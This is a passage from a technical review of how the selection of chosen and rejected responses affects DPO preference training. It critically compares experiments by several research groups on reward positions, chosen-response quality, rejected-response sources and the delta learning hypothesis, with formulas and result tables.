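The paper's results do contain some approximate repeats. A response two standard deviations below the mean has nearly the same score whether it comes from 200 candidates or 400, so pairings at fixed positions should perform about equally well at both sample sizes. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two below scored 48.18% at N = 200 and 50.71% at N = 400, a difference of 2.5 points. Pairing a response two above with one that was one above scored 34.63% and 35.15%, a difference of 0.5 points.

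*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, a later study with the same first author, gives another estimate. The researchers trained each of three models separately on three random sets of prompts of equal size. The highest and lowest win rates differed by 2.7 points for one model and by less than one point for the other two.

Differences of two or three points between single runs are therefore weak evidence. The data cannot show whether the best rejected response lies at the mean or one or two standard deviations below it, or whether the chosen response should be the best candidate or one two standard deviations above the mean. There is stronger evidence that using the worst candidate as the rejected response lowers the score. It scored 5.0 points lower than a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean at N = 200, with the best candidate as chosen, and 7.1 and 11.4 points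 lower in the two comparisons at N = 400.

### Beyond two standard deviations

Xiao and colleagues also tried positions three and four standard deviations from the mean on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the best candidate as the chosen response, the result was 44.10% when the rejected response was three standard deviations below the mean, 43.61% when it was four below, and 43.11% when it was the worst candidate. They found no substantial difference between these positions and the worst candidate, and concluded that going beyond two standard deviations has no benefit.

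The similarity largely results from the method. With 200 candidates and normally distributed scores, fewer than 1% of prompts have a candidate more than four standard deviations below the mean, so the candidate closest to that point is nearly always the worst one. For about 76% of prompts, no candidate is more than three standard deviations below the mean either, so the worst candidate is again the closest. The three training sets must have consisted mostly of the same pairs. The same problem occurs above the mean, where choosing responses at three and four standard deviations gave 48.26% and 48.11%, compared with 48.12% for the best candidate.

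So the experiment shows that results change little when nearly all the texts stay the same, but not what would happen with a response truly four standard deviations below the mean.

The lower edge of the plateau must lie between two standard deviations below the mean and the typical position of the worst of 200, which is about 2.75 below under a normal distribution. The results for best-versus-worst pairing suggest the edge is near the top of this range. They were good at N = 20, where the worst candidate lies 1.9 standard deviations below the mean on average, but poor at N = 60, where it lies 2.3 below. Such a sharp edge would be surprising if a small loss of quality were the only cause. But each result comes from one run, and if some responses are badly broken, the worst candidate may lie much further below the mean than a normal distribution predicts.

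### Evidence from code and mathematics

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, also found that a rejected response can be too bad or too close to correct. They used larger models than most studies of this question, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and tested them on programming and mathematics.

In the programming experiments, they first trained each student model on correct solutions by GPT-4o, then used DPO with further GPT-4o solutions as the chosen responses. Every rejected response was a program that failed at least one test. For each student, they kept the prompts, chosen responses and training settings the same and changed only the source of the rejected responses. They scored each student by the share of its programs that passed the tests, averaged over four attempts at each of 5,000 new problems.

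When gibberish of the same length replaced the rejected responses, the 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter students did little better than with further training on the chosen responses alone. The 7-billion-parameter student gained somewhat more. Incorrect programs written for other prompts worked better than gibberish at every model size, by up to 1.28 points. Those programs still beat gibberish by up to 0.73 points after their tokens were shuffled. The rejected response has to resemble an attempt at the task, at least in its vocabulary.

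Near misses were also less useful. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 59.73% when the rejected responses came from an original model of the same size, and 63.28% when they all came from a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. Mixtures of the two gave scores in between.

Besides quality, a rejected response's probability under the reference model may also matter. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues took eight wrong programs per prompt from the same source and selected either more or less probable ones as rejected responses. They kept only prompts where the selected programs passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. Less probable programs gave better results for every source. The largest difference was 63.14% versus 61.88%.

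These results support choosing rejected responses from a middle range in larger models. They don't show where that range falls on Xiao and colleagues' scale, because Cai and colleagues measured probability and test results rather than reward. Cai and colleagues also took the chosen responses from a stronger model. Rejecting responses with a reward two standard deviations below the mean might work partly because these responses tend to be recognisably wrong without being near misses, but neither study tested this.

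### A rule for larger samples

Xiao and colleagues turned their findings into a simple procedure:

1. Sample five responses to a prompt and score them.
2. Take the lowest-scored of the five as the rejected response.
3. Sample and score more responses, up to a total of N.
4. Take the highest-scored of all N as the chosen response.
5. Do this for every prompt, then train the model with DPO.

At N = 5, this is the same as best-versus-worst pairing. As N grows, the chosen response improves while the rejected response stays the same. Xiao and colleagues confirmed on 1,000 prompts that the average score of the three best responses keeps rising as N grows.

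They describe the worst of five responses as an effective stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but it is usually much better than that. Under a normal distribution, it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and it falls two or more below for just 11% of prompts. A developer would need the worst of about 27 candidates to reach two standard deviations on average. So if picking the worst of five works, it cannot be because it finds the recommended position. The plateau is a better explanation, since 1.16 standard deviations below the mean is well inside it.

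With this rule, all four models improved as N rose from 5 to 200, although the gains became smaller in some cases and Llama-3-8B-Instruct did slightly worse at N = 200 than at N = 100. Xiao and colleagues also tried the rule on that model with a different reward model, Skywork, and the win rate rose and then levelled off. This result supports keeping the rejected response fixed while improving the chosen one. However, they didn't repeat the 21 pairings with Skywork, so it doesn't show that using the worst candidate as the rejected response is also harmful under a second reward model.

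The extra candidates made almost no difference on academic tests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 61.43% on ARC, a set of school science questions, at both N = 5 and N = 200. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored 76.88% at N = 5 and 77.26% at N = 200. Before DPO, it had scored 57.25% on ARC and 75.06% on GSM8K.

*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* reports a partial test of the rule, with less encouraging results. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on pairs from five candidates and got a length-controlled win rate of 34.37%. They then took the chosen response from 20 candidates for the hardest prompts, those where the model's responses had the lowest average score. Two versions of this experiment gave win rates of 33.64% and 33.17%. These differences are within the range of chance, so the experiment shows no benefit, but it isn't evidence of harm. It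 also leaves open whether improving the chosen responses for easier prompts would have helped.

### The gain and its cost

Xiao and colleagues compare their method with the scores that Meng and colleagues published for the same model and reward model at N = 5. Meng and colleagues trained the model separately with DPO and with SimPO, their own loss, which uses no reference model. The table adds Xiao and colleagues' result for best-versus-worst pairing at N = 5. Arena-Hard is a second benchmark on which a judge model compares answers, and its questions are harder.

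| Training data and method | N | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, DPO | 5 | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| Meng and colleagues, SimPO | 5 | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues, DPO, best versus worst | 5 | 45.2% | 47.9% | not reported |
| Xiao and colleagues, DPO, best versus worst | 400 | 42.0% | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues, SimPO, best versus worst | 400 | 44.6% | 43.9% | 34.8% |
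| Xiao and colleagues, DPO, their method | 400 | 49.1% | 50.2% | 37.3% |

The win rates in the last row match those of the model trained on the best candidate and a response two standard deviations below the mean, so the row does not appear to come from the five-step rule. The table therefore shows how well a model can perform with 400 candidates and a well-placed rejected response, but not how well it performs when the rejected response is the worst of five.

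The gain over Xiao and colleagues' own N = 5 result is 3.9 points in the length-controlled win rate and 2.4 points in the raw one, but the length-controlled gain over Meng and colleagues' DPO result is only 0.9 points. Meng and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for similar models' raw win rates, so a gain of 0.9 could easily be chance. They also tuned the learning rate and $\beta$ carefully for each method, and better tuning may improve the win rate as much as most of the extra candidates do. Their SimPO model is still 4.6 points ahead on the length-controlled measure, though slightly behind on the other two.

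Sampling 400 candidates for each UltraFeedback prompt means generating and scoring about 25.6 million responses. That is a lot of computation for a gain of four points if changes that need less are available. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with the stronger ArmoRM, their DPO result rose from 40.3% to 48.2% with no additional candidates. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, training the Tulu model on only the easiest 30% of prompts raised its win rate from 34.37% to 38.89%. Ranking the prompts took about ten samples per prompt.

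Most of the 400 candidates may also be unnecessary. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did about as well with a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean as with the best of 400, and the best of about 27 candidates reaches that level on average. Pairing such a chosen response with a rejected response one standard deviation below the mean, which is close to the worst of five, gave 48.41%. A developer who took the best of 27 and the worst of five might get most of the benefit with about five times the usual number of samples instead of 80 times. The result could be somewhat worse in practice, because the quality of the best of 27 varies from prompt to prompt, whereas Xiao and colleagues picked responses close to a fixed point.

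## The case that the chosen response matters most

If rejected responses of quite different quality work about equally well, the quality of the chosen response may explain most of the result. Pan and colleagues argue for this using a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss and experiments that vary one response at a time. The experiments support a large role for the chosen response, but they also show that the rejected response has some effect and that its source may matter more than its score.

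### The policy that minimises the loss

For a given prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the probability that the chosen response is the text $y$, and $\pi_l(y)$ the probability that the rejected response is $y$. Suppose that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions. For any two texts $a$ and $b$, the data then contain $a$ chosen over $b$ with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ chosen over $a$ with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss for these two texts is lowest when the implicit reward margin equals the logarithm of the odds:

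$$m(a,b) = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

The first equality holds for any data if the fraction is replaced by the observed odds, as *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) shows. Independence is what splits the odds into one term for each text. The margin is also a difference between two implicit rewards, so the model can satisfy the condition for all pairs at once by making each text's implicit reward equal to $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. Solving for the policy gives

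$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO therefore raises the probability of texts that are chosen more often than rejected, and a small $\beta$ makes the change much larger. A text that is chosen 1.5 times as often as rejected gets a weight of 1.5 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 58 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the optimal policy equals the distribution of chosen responses.

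Real pairs, however, are rarely independent. Suppose a model writes only two texts, equally often, and people prefer the first 90% of the time. If a developer samples two responses, has a person label them and trains with $\beta = 1$, the policy with the lowest loss favours the first text by 9 to 1. Putting the chosen and rejected frequencies into the formula gives only 5.4 to 1. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, point out that when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum can be the same regardless of how the responses were sampled. They call this result fragile because it depends on that model of preferences.

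Labels from a reward model cause a different problem. If $a$ always beats $b$, the odds are infinite and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A model can then minimise the loss just by giving the rejected text zero probability. A proof in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) uses a policy that minimises the DPO loss while giving the chosen text a probability of only 0.1. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of training than to where a real run ends.

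### Why good responses have to be in the data

Pan and colleagues also analyse a single training step. A response's log-probability relative to the reference model changes in proportion to how often the response appears in the data. The change is also proportional to the response's actual win rate against the responses it is paired with, minus the win rate that the current model predicts. A good response therefore becomes more probable if the model underestimates its win rate, and less probable if the model overestimates it. If a response never appears in the data, DPO gives no direct signal to produce it, however good it is.

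This coverage argument is a reason to sample more candidates per prompt. If the model writes an unusually good response once in 200 attempts, the chance of getting at least one is 2.5% with five candidates and 63% with 200. With five candidates, most prompts will have no response that directly shows the model can do that well.

Like Su and colleagues' theorem on wide margins, the proof does not account for generalisation. In a real model, training on similar answers can still make a missing answer more likely. Coverage is better understood as having the right kinds of responses than as having particular texts.

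### When the rejected response makes little difference

The ratio in the formula is close to zero wherever chosen responses are very rare, almost regardless of how common rejected responses are. Two sets of rejected responses that differ only where chosen responses are very rare should therefore lead to similar policies. The table gives an invented example with $\beta = 1$. Each row shows how often one kind of response occurs.

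| Distribution | Good | Ordinary | Poor | Terrible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Chosen responses | 60% | 38% | 1% | 1% |
| Rejected responses, mostly poor | 10% | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Resulting policy | 65.1% | 34.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Rejected responses, mostly terrible | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Resulting policy | 64.5% | 34.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Rejected responses, often good | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
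| Resulting policy | 38.2% | 60.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Replacing poor rejected responses with terrible ones hardly changes the policy. Rejecting good responses more often harms the policy, because it lowers the ratio of chosen to rejected probability for the responses that are often chosen. This fits the plateau that Xiao and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain their poor results when the rejected response was the worst of 400 candidates.

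The formula alone doesn't make the chosen response more important, since the two distributions enter it symmetrically. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) runs it in the other direction. If the chosen responses are ordinary samples from the reference model, a developer can in principle still reach a target policy $\pi^*$ by drawing the rejected responses from

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

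With $\beta = 0.1$, rejecting one text about 21% less often than another, relative to how often the reference model writes each, is enough to make it ten times as probable relative to the other. So the claim that the chosen response matters most depends on how real rejected responses are distributed, and testing it requires experiments.

### Five levels of quality

Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model that had been through SFT but not DPO. They used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. For each prompt they gathered five responses from existing data sets and other models, scored them with a Skywork reward model and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. To build preference pairs, they kept one response fixed and varied the other. They averaged the results over three training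 runs.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the mean reward scores for UltraFeedback. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.7%.

| Chosen and rejected response | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best and low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5% | 19.2% |
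| Best and medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best and high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High and worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium and worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low and worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best raised performance by 10.7 points. Improving the rejected response from worst to high lowered performance by 2.9 points, even though it was a larger change in reward. Per unit of reward, changing the chosen response had about five times the effect of changing the rejected one. Pairing the best response with the second best also beat pairing the second best with the worst, even though the gap was less than half as wide.

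Pan and colleagues' finding of no consistent trend as the rejected response changes holds for Open Assistant 2 but not for UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, the win rate, the MMLU general-knowledge score and the IFEval score all fell at every step as the rejected response improved. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the highest win rate on both data sets. The evidence supports the view that the rejected response matters less than the chosen one, but not that it has no effect.

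The design also can't show whether an extremely bad rejected response does harm. The worst of five responses is much less extreme than the worst of 400, and the five here came mostly from other models.

### Separating quality from the gap

In the experiment above, a better chosen response also widened the gap. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built six training sets from the original UltraFeedback answers. Some had similar gaps but different chosen responses, and others had identical chosen responses but different gaps.

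| Mean score of chosen responses | Mean gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The sets ranked in the same order by win rate as by the scores of their chosen responses, and the set with the widest gap came third. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant added 8.7 points to the win rate when the gap was wide and 7.1 when it was narrow. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other, which could be chance.

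Pan and colleagues also attribute gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points to wider gaps, in a comparison they say holds the quality of the chosen responses constant. But the chosen responses in the wide-gap sets scored 0.58 and 1.44 points higher, so part of those gains probably comes from better chosen responses.

These results seem to conflict with Xiao and colleagues' experiment. Here, improving both responses while keeping the gap between them the same helped, whereas Xiao and colleagues got better results from the lower of two pairs with equal gaps. The difference may be due to how good the chosen responses already were. Both chosen responses Xiao and colleagues compared were at least two standard deviations above the average of the model's own answers. The weaker chosen responses in the UltraFeedback sets came from a mixed group of older models, and many may have been no better than what the Tulu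 model would have written. Improving the chosen response may matter most until it is clearly better than the model's usual answer.

The evidence from reasoning tasks is more mixed. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs of mathematical solutions. The rejected solutions all came from one 3-billion-parameter model, while the chosen ones came from six models with 4 to 49 billion parameters. Stronger sources of chosen solutions barely improved mathematics scores but steadily improved scores on science questions and programming. They suggest that the model was already too good at mathematics to gain much. Better chosen solutions also widened the quality gap within pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether chosen quality or the gap produced the gains in science and programming. They also found that DPO can work when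 the chosen solutions come from a weak model, which is hard to explain by chosen quality alone.

### The source of the rejected response

The reward score may not measure what matters most about a rejected response. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues started from the pairs of best and low responses and replaced some of the rejected responses with ones sampled from the Tulu model. Replacing 10% raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% gave 39.2%. This effect was larger than that of moving the rejected response from worst to high. With weaker chosen responses, the same change added no more than about two points.

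Their summary statistics list the same mean scores for the chosen and rejected responses before and after the 10% replacement, so the reward margin can't explain the improvement. But the procedure in their appendix also makes the model's own response the chosen one whenever it scores higher than the original. If they followed that procedure, better chosen responses could explain some of the gain.

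Cai and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, because they kept the chosen responses fixed. They tested 18 pairings of a student model, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and a smaller model that supplied wrong programs as the rejected responses. In all 18, the student did better than when the wrong programs came from the student itself or from the original model of the same size. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 3.1 points higher on programming and 1.9 higher on mathematics with wrong answers from a 3-billion-parameter model than with wrong answers from the original 14-billion-parameter model. A developer can therefore lose a few points by choosing a worse source of rejected responses, even if the chosen responses are good.

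The two studies suggest different sources for the rejected responses. The Tulu model improved when some of its own responses were used as the rejected ones, while Cai and colleagues' student models learned less from their own failures. The students had already trained on correct solutions from the stronger model that also wrote the chosen responses, so their failures may have been closer to the chosen responses than the Tulu model's own responses were to its chosen ones.

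### When DPO becomes supervised fine-tuning

Suppose that the chosen responses are fixed, perhaps because people or a stronger model wrote them, and that the model in training supplies a fresh rejected response at every step. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO then approximates SFT on the chosen responses. While implicit reward margins are small, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the rejected part of the update averages to zero:

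$$\mathbb{E}_{y_l \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Pushing down each response in proportion to how often the model writes it lowers all of them by the same factor. Because probabilities have to sum to 1, nothing changes on average. What remains is the push towards the chosen responses, plus a small correction from the variation in the weights:

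$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \text{constant}$$

The last term measures how far the model has moved from the reference model and discourages it from going further.

The approximation gets worse as margins grow and the weights fall. It also requires new rejected responses throughout training, whereas the usual pipeline samples all its candidates beforehand.

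In the test of this result, both methods used the best responses as examples to learn from. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 35.8% with SFT and 37.6% with this online form of DPO. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 18.7% and 19.0%. Scores on the four other tests differed by less than one point, but online DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons overall.

SFT's win rate also came close to the 36.5% that ordinary DPO had reached on UltraFeedback with best-versus-worst pairs, so nearly all the improvement in win rate was available without rejected responses. Rejected responses were more useful on other tests. Ordinary DPO scored 77.4% on IFEval and 62.2% on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, while SFT scored 74.1% and 57.1%.

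SPIN, an older method introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), has nearly the same set-up. It treats existing example answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected, then repeats the process with the improved model. With a logistic loss, its objective is similar to DPO's. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues show that this kind of training moves the model towards the distribution of the example answers, which is also the aim of SFT. They warn that the signal becomes unreliable on prompts where the example answer is no better than the model's own.

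### Random rejected responses

If the rejected response matters little, pairing the best response with a random one should work about as well as pairing it with the worst. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment in *RS-DPO* as evidence that it does. In that experiment, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and compared several ways of using them. They used 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 12,193 from WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers.

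The table shows win rates on 300 questions from the original AlpacaEval, which has a weaker baseline than AlpacaEval 2 and no length correction. The win rates have standard errors of 2.6 to 2.8 points. The table also shows scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers in short conversations on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval | Helpfulness, MT-Bench | WebGPT, AlpacaEval | WebGPT, MT-Bench |
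|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 |
| DPO, best versus worst | 72.5% | 5.34 | 69.2% | 5.24 |
| DPO, best versus random | 70.0% | 5.07 | 69.9% | 5.04 |
| SFT on the best response | 60.2% | 4.84 | 68.2% | 5.15 |

In Khaki and colleagues' experiments, pairing the best response with a random one did as well on AlpacaEval as pairing it with the worst, within the margin of error. On MT-Bench, the random pairing did worse both times and ended slightly below the model's starting score. They favour pairing the best with the worst, because a random rejected response is sometimes a good one.

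The last row also limits the comparison with SFT. On the helpfulness prompts, SFT on the best responses did not raise the win rate, while DPO with the same chosen responses and random rejected ones raised it by nearly ten points. The chosen responses here were the model's own, whereas those in Pan and colleagues' test came mostly from other models. SFT may be a good substitute for DPO only when the chosen responses contain enough that is new to the model.

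Khaki and colleagues' method keeps every pair whose reward margin exceeds a threshold, even when the chosen response isn't the best of the 16. It produced several times as many pairs and better scores on the helpfulness prompts. When they cut the set to 10,300 pairs, the MT-Bench score was 5.37, about the same as the 5.34 for best-versus-worst. Using chosen responses below the best of 16 therefore did no visible harm, although the smaller set may also have covered fewer prompts.

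### What this means for sampling more candidates

Pan and colleagues attribute earlier gains from larger samples to better chosen responses, but they never varied the number of candidates, N, themselves. The formula doesn't settle the question either, because taken literally it gives the same optimum for 5 candidates as for 200. Under best-versus-worst pairing, the highest-scored text the model can write is never rejected, so its ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is infinite at every N. Any difference has to come from what a model learns in limited training, where the quality of the sampled responses matters.

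If the chosen response matters most, the benefit of sampling more candidates should follow the expected score of the best one, which rises less with each added candidate. A developer would have to score all the candidates to find the best, but could use almost any clearly worse candidate as the rejected response.

Xiao and colleagues' results partly fit this account. Raising N helped when the rejected response remained the worst of five, but not when the rejected response got worse as the chosen one got better, so a bad enough rejected response must be able to cancel the benefit. A chosen response at about the level of the best of 27 worked as well as the best of 400, so the case for improving the chosen response is strongest for samples of up to a few dozen candidates.

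## The case that the difference between the responses is enough

A chosen response may only need to be better than the rejected one, not good in itself. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs written by two smaller models. The model improved about as much as it did when trained on pairs written by much larger models and judged by GPT-4o. Pan and colleagues' results suggest instead that the quality of the chosen response matters.

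With this method, the data can also grow only in the number of pairs (M). A developer takes one response from each of two models and labels the better model's response as chosen, without sampling many candidates or scoring them.

### The hypothesis

Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the utility of response $y$ to prompt $x$, which can stand for human preference or for anything else a developer wants more of. Geng and colleagues propose that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x, y_w) > \mu(x, y_l)$, that meet two conditions for a given model:

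1. **Low absolute utility.** The chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it makes the model worse or at best doesn't help.
2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pair improves the model beyond the utility of the chosen response.

This is a claim that such pairs exist, not that every pair with a better and a worse response will work.

The idea came from a pilot experiment in which the team removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, then trained two Llama models on the rest. The 8-billion-parameter model initially averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks. SFT on the chosen answers lowered this to 56.1, while training with DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 64.5. The 3-billion-parameter model started at 57.8 and scored 54.0 after SFT or 59.0 after DPO. These results are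 plausible because SFT trains a stronger model to imitate a weak answer, while the DPO loss depends only on how the two answers compare.

### The bold-sections experiment

For a controlled test of the hypothesis, Geng and colleagues defined utility as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings when the prompt asked for bold sections. They had the model write responses with exact numbers of sections, and trained it on 16,384 examples in several ways.

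| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Average number written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

The model normally writes more than three sections, and SFT on three-section responses reduced the number. DPO on pairs that preferred three sections over two increased it almost fourteenfold. Reversing the pairs cut the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of sections left it nearly unchanged, so the increase came from preferring the response with more sections, not from DPO training in general.

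The experiment also shows that a model can learn to overdo the preferred feature. If a response with three sections is preferred to one with two, the model can learn that more sections are better, but not how many are enough. In the paper's example, the trained model puts almost every word in bold, which succeeds by the chosen measure but is useless to a reader.

A second experiment used general quality instead of formatting. On 50,000 prompts, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Because the chosen responses came from the model itself, they were exactly as good as its current output. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same responses lowered it to 62.7 and training on reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The order of these results fits the hypothesis, but a gain of 0.4 points is small enough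 to be chance.

### Matching a much more expensive dataset

The main test started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the Tulu model before preference training. Tulu's developers had built their preference data from the responses of many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o score them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used one small model to generate all the chosen responses and the next smaller model in its family to generate all the rejected ones. Each dataset built this way had 264,806 pairs and needed no judge.

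The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks. Before preference training, the Tulu model scored 57.2.

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tulu model after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data | several models, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

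The 0.4-point lead over the original data means little, so the two datasets are best treated as equal. The 63.4 score is the best of five training runs with different random seeds, after a search over training settings and dataset sizes. Tulu 3's developers also picked their best run, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The approach also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another open model. Its average rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the 3B-over-1.5B Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its own developers' preference data.

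The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote the chosen responses, is about as good as the Tulu model overall but scores twice as high on MATH, a test of competition mathematics (63.1 against 31.2). The Tulu model's MATH score may therefore rise to 42.6 because it is learning from a model that is better at mathematics. Benchmarks where the Qwen model was the weaker of the two are a better test of the hypothesis.

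| Test | Pair | Model that wrote the chosen responses | Tulu model before | Tulu model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 76.0 | 81.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 76.0 | 79.8 |
| IFEval | Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval | Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 44.2 | 71.3 | 72.5 |

In all four rows, the trained model is better than both its starting point and the model whose responses it learned to prefer. This is good evidence for the hypothesis. The gains are smaller when the chosen responses are much worse than the Tulu model's own, which suggests that their absolute quality still matters somewhat.

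Labelling pairs by model size worked about as well as labelling them with GPT-4o. GPT-4o agreed with the size labels on 80.5% of the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, and relabelling the pairs with its verdicts gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size labels. If GPT-4o was usually right where the two disagreed, a substantial share of the size labels were wrong but did no visible harm. That would weaken the argument that wide margins help mainly by preventing wrong labels.

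### How large the difference has to be

Geng and colleagues then varied the gap in quality between the responses. The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which allow 21 pairings of a larger model with a smaller one. They built a dataset of 100,000 prompts for each pairing and trained the Tulu model separately on each dataset. GPT-4o scored the quality of 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

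Performance rose with the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tulu 3 data fell on the same curve. Both that dataset and the 3B-over-1.5B pairs are past the point where the curve flattens, which may explain why they did equally well even though their chosen responses averaged 4.44 and 3.98 respectively.

Training on 72B over 32B and on 72B over 14B made the Tulu model worse than it was before training. In both pairings, even the rejected responses came from a model much stronger than the Tulu model. DPO was therefore pushing it away from answers better than its own, and the probabilities of both responses fell during training. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar but milder effect, with poor results when the rejected responses were above the model's own average.

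The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a larger gap from the effect of a worse rejected response. For any model that wrote the chosen responses, the only way to widen the gap was to use a weaker model for the rejected ones. The rising part of the curve could therefore partly reflect the benefit of rejecting clearly worse answers. The threshold of 0.55 is a difference between two models' averages, so it doesn't translate into a minimum margin for individual pairs or into the standard deviations that Xiao and colleagues used.

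To assess the effect of chosen quality, the team compared the best result for each model that supplied chosen responses. Once that model was about as good as the Tulu model, using a stronger one brought little further gain. The lack of a clear advantage for larger models is more convincing because the comparison favoured them: the 72B model could be paired with six other models, and the 3B model with only two. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model also produced a larger gain than SFT on responses from the 72B model. However, the Tulu model had already had SFT on strong data, which probably left less for further SFT to add.

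### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from a difference can work in logistic regression, a simple method for answering yes-or-no questions. Each classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the vector of a perfect classifier. Two teachers label every example, and training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's label and less likely to give the worse teacher's. These two effects cancel where the teachers agree. On average over all examples, the student's vector moves in the direction of the better teacher's vector minus the worse teacher's, both scaled to length 1.

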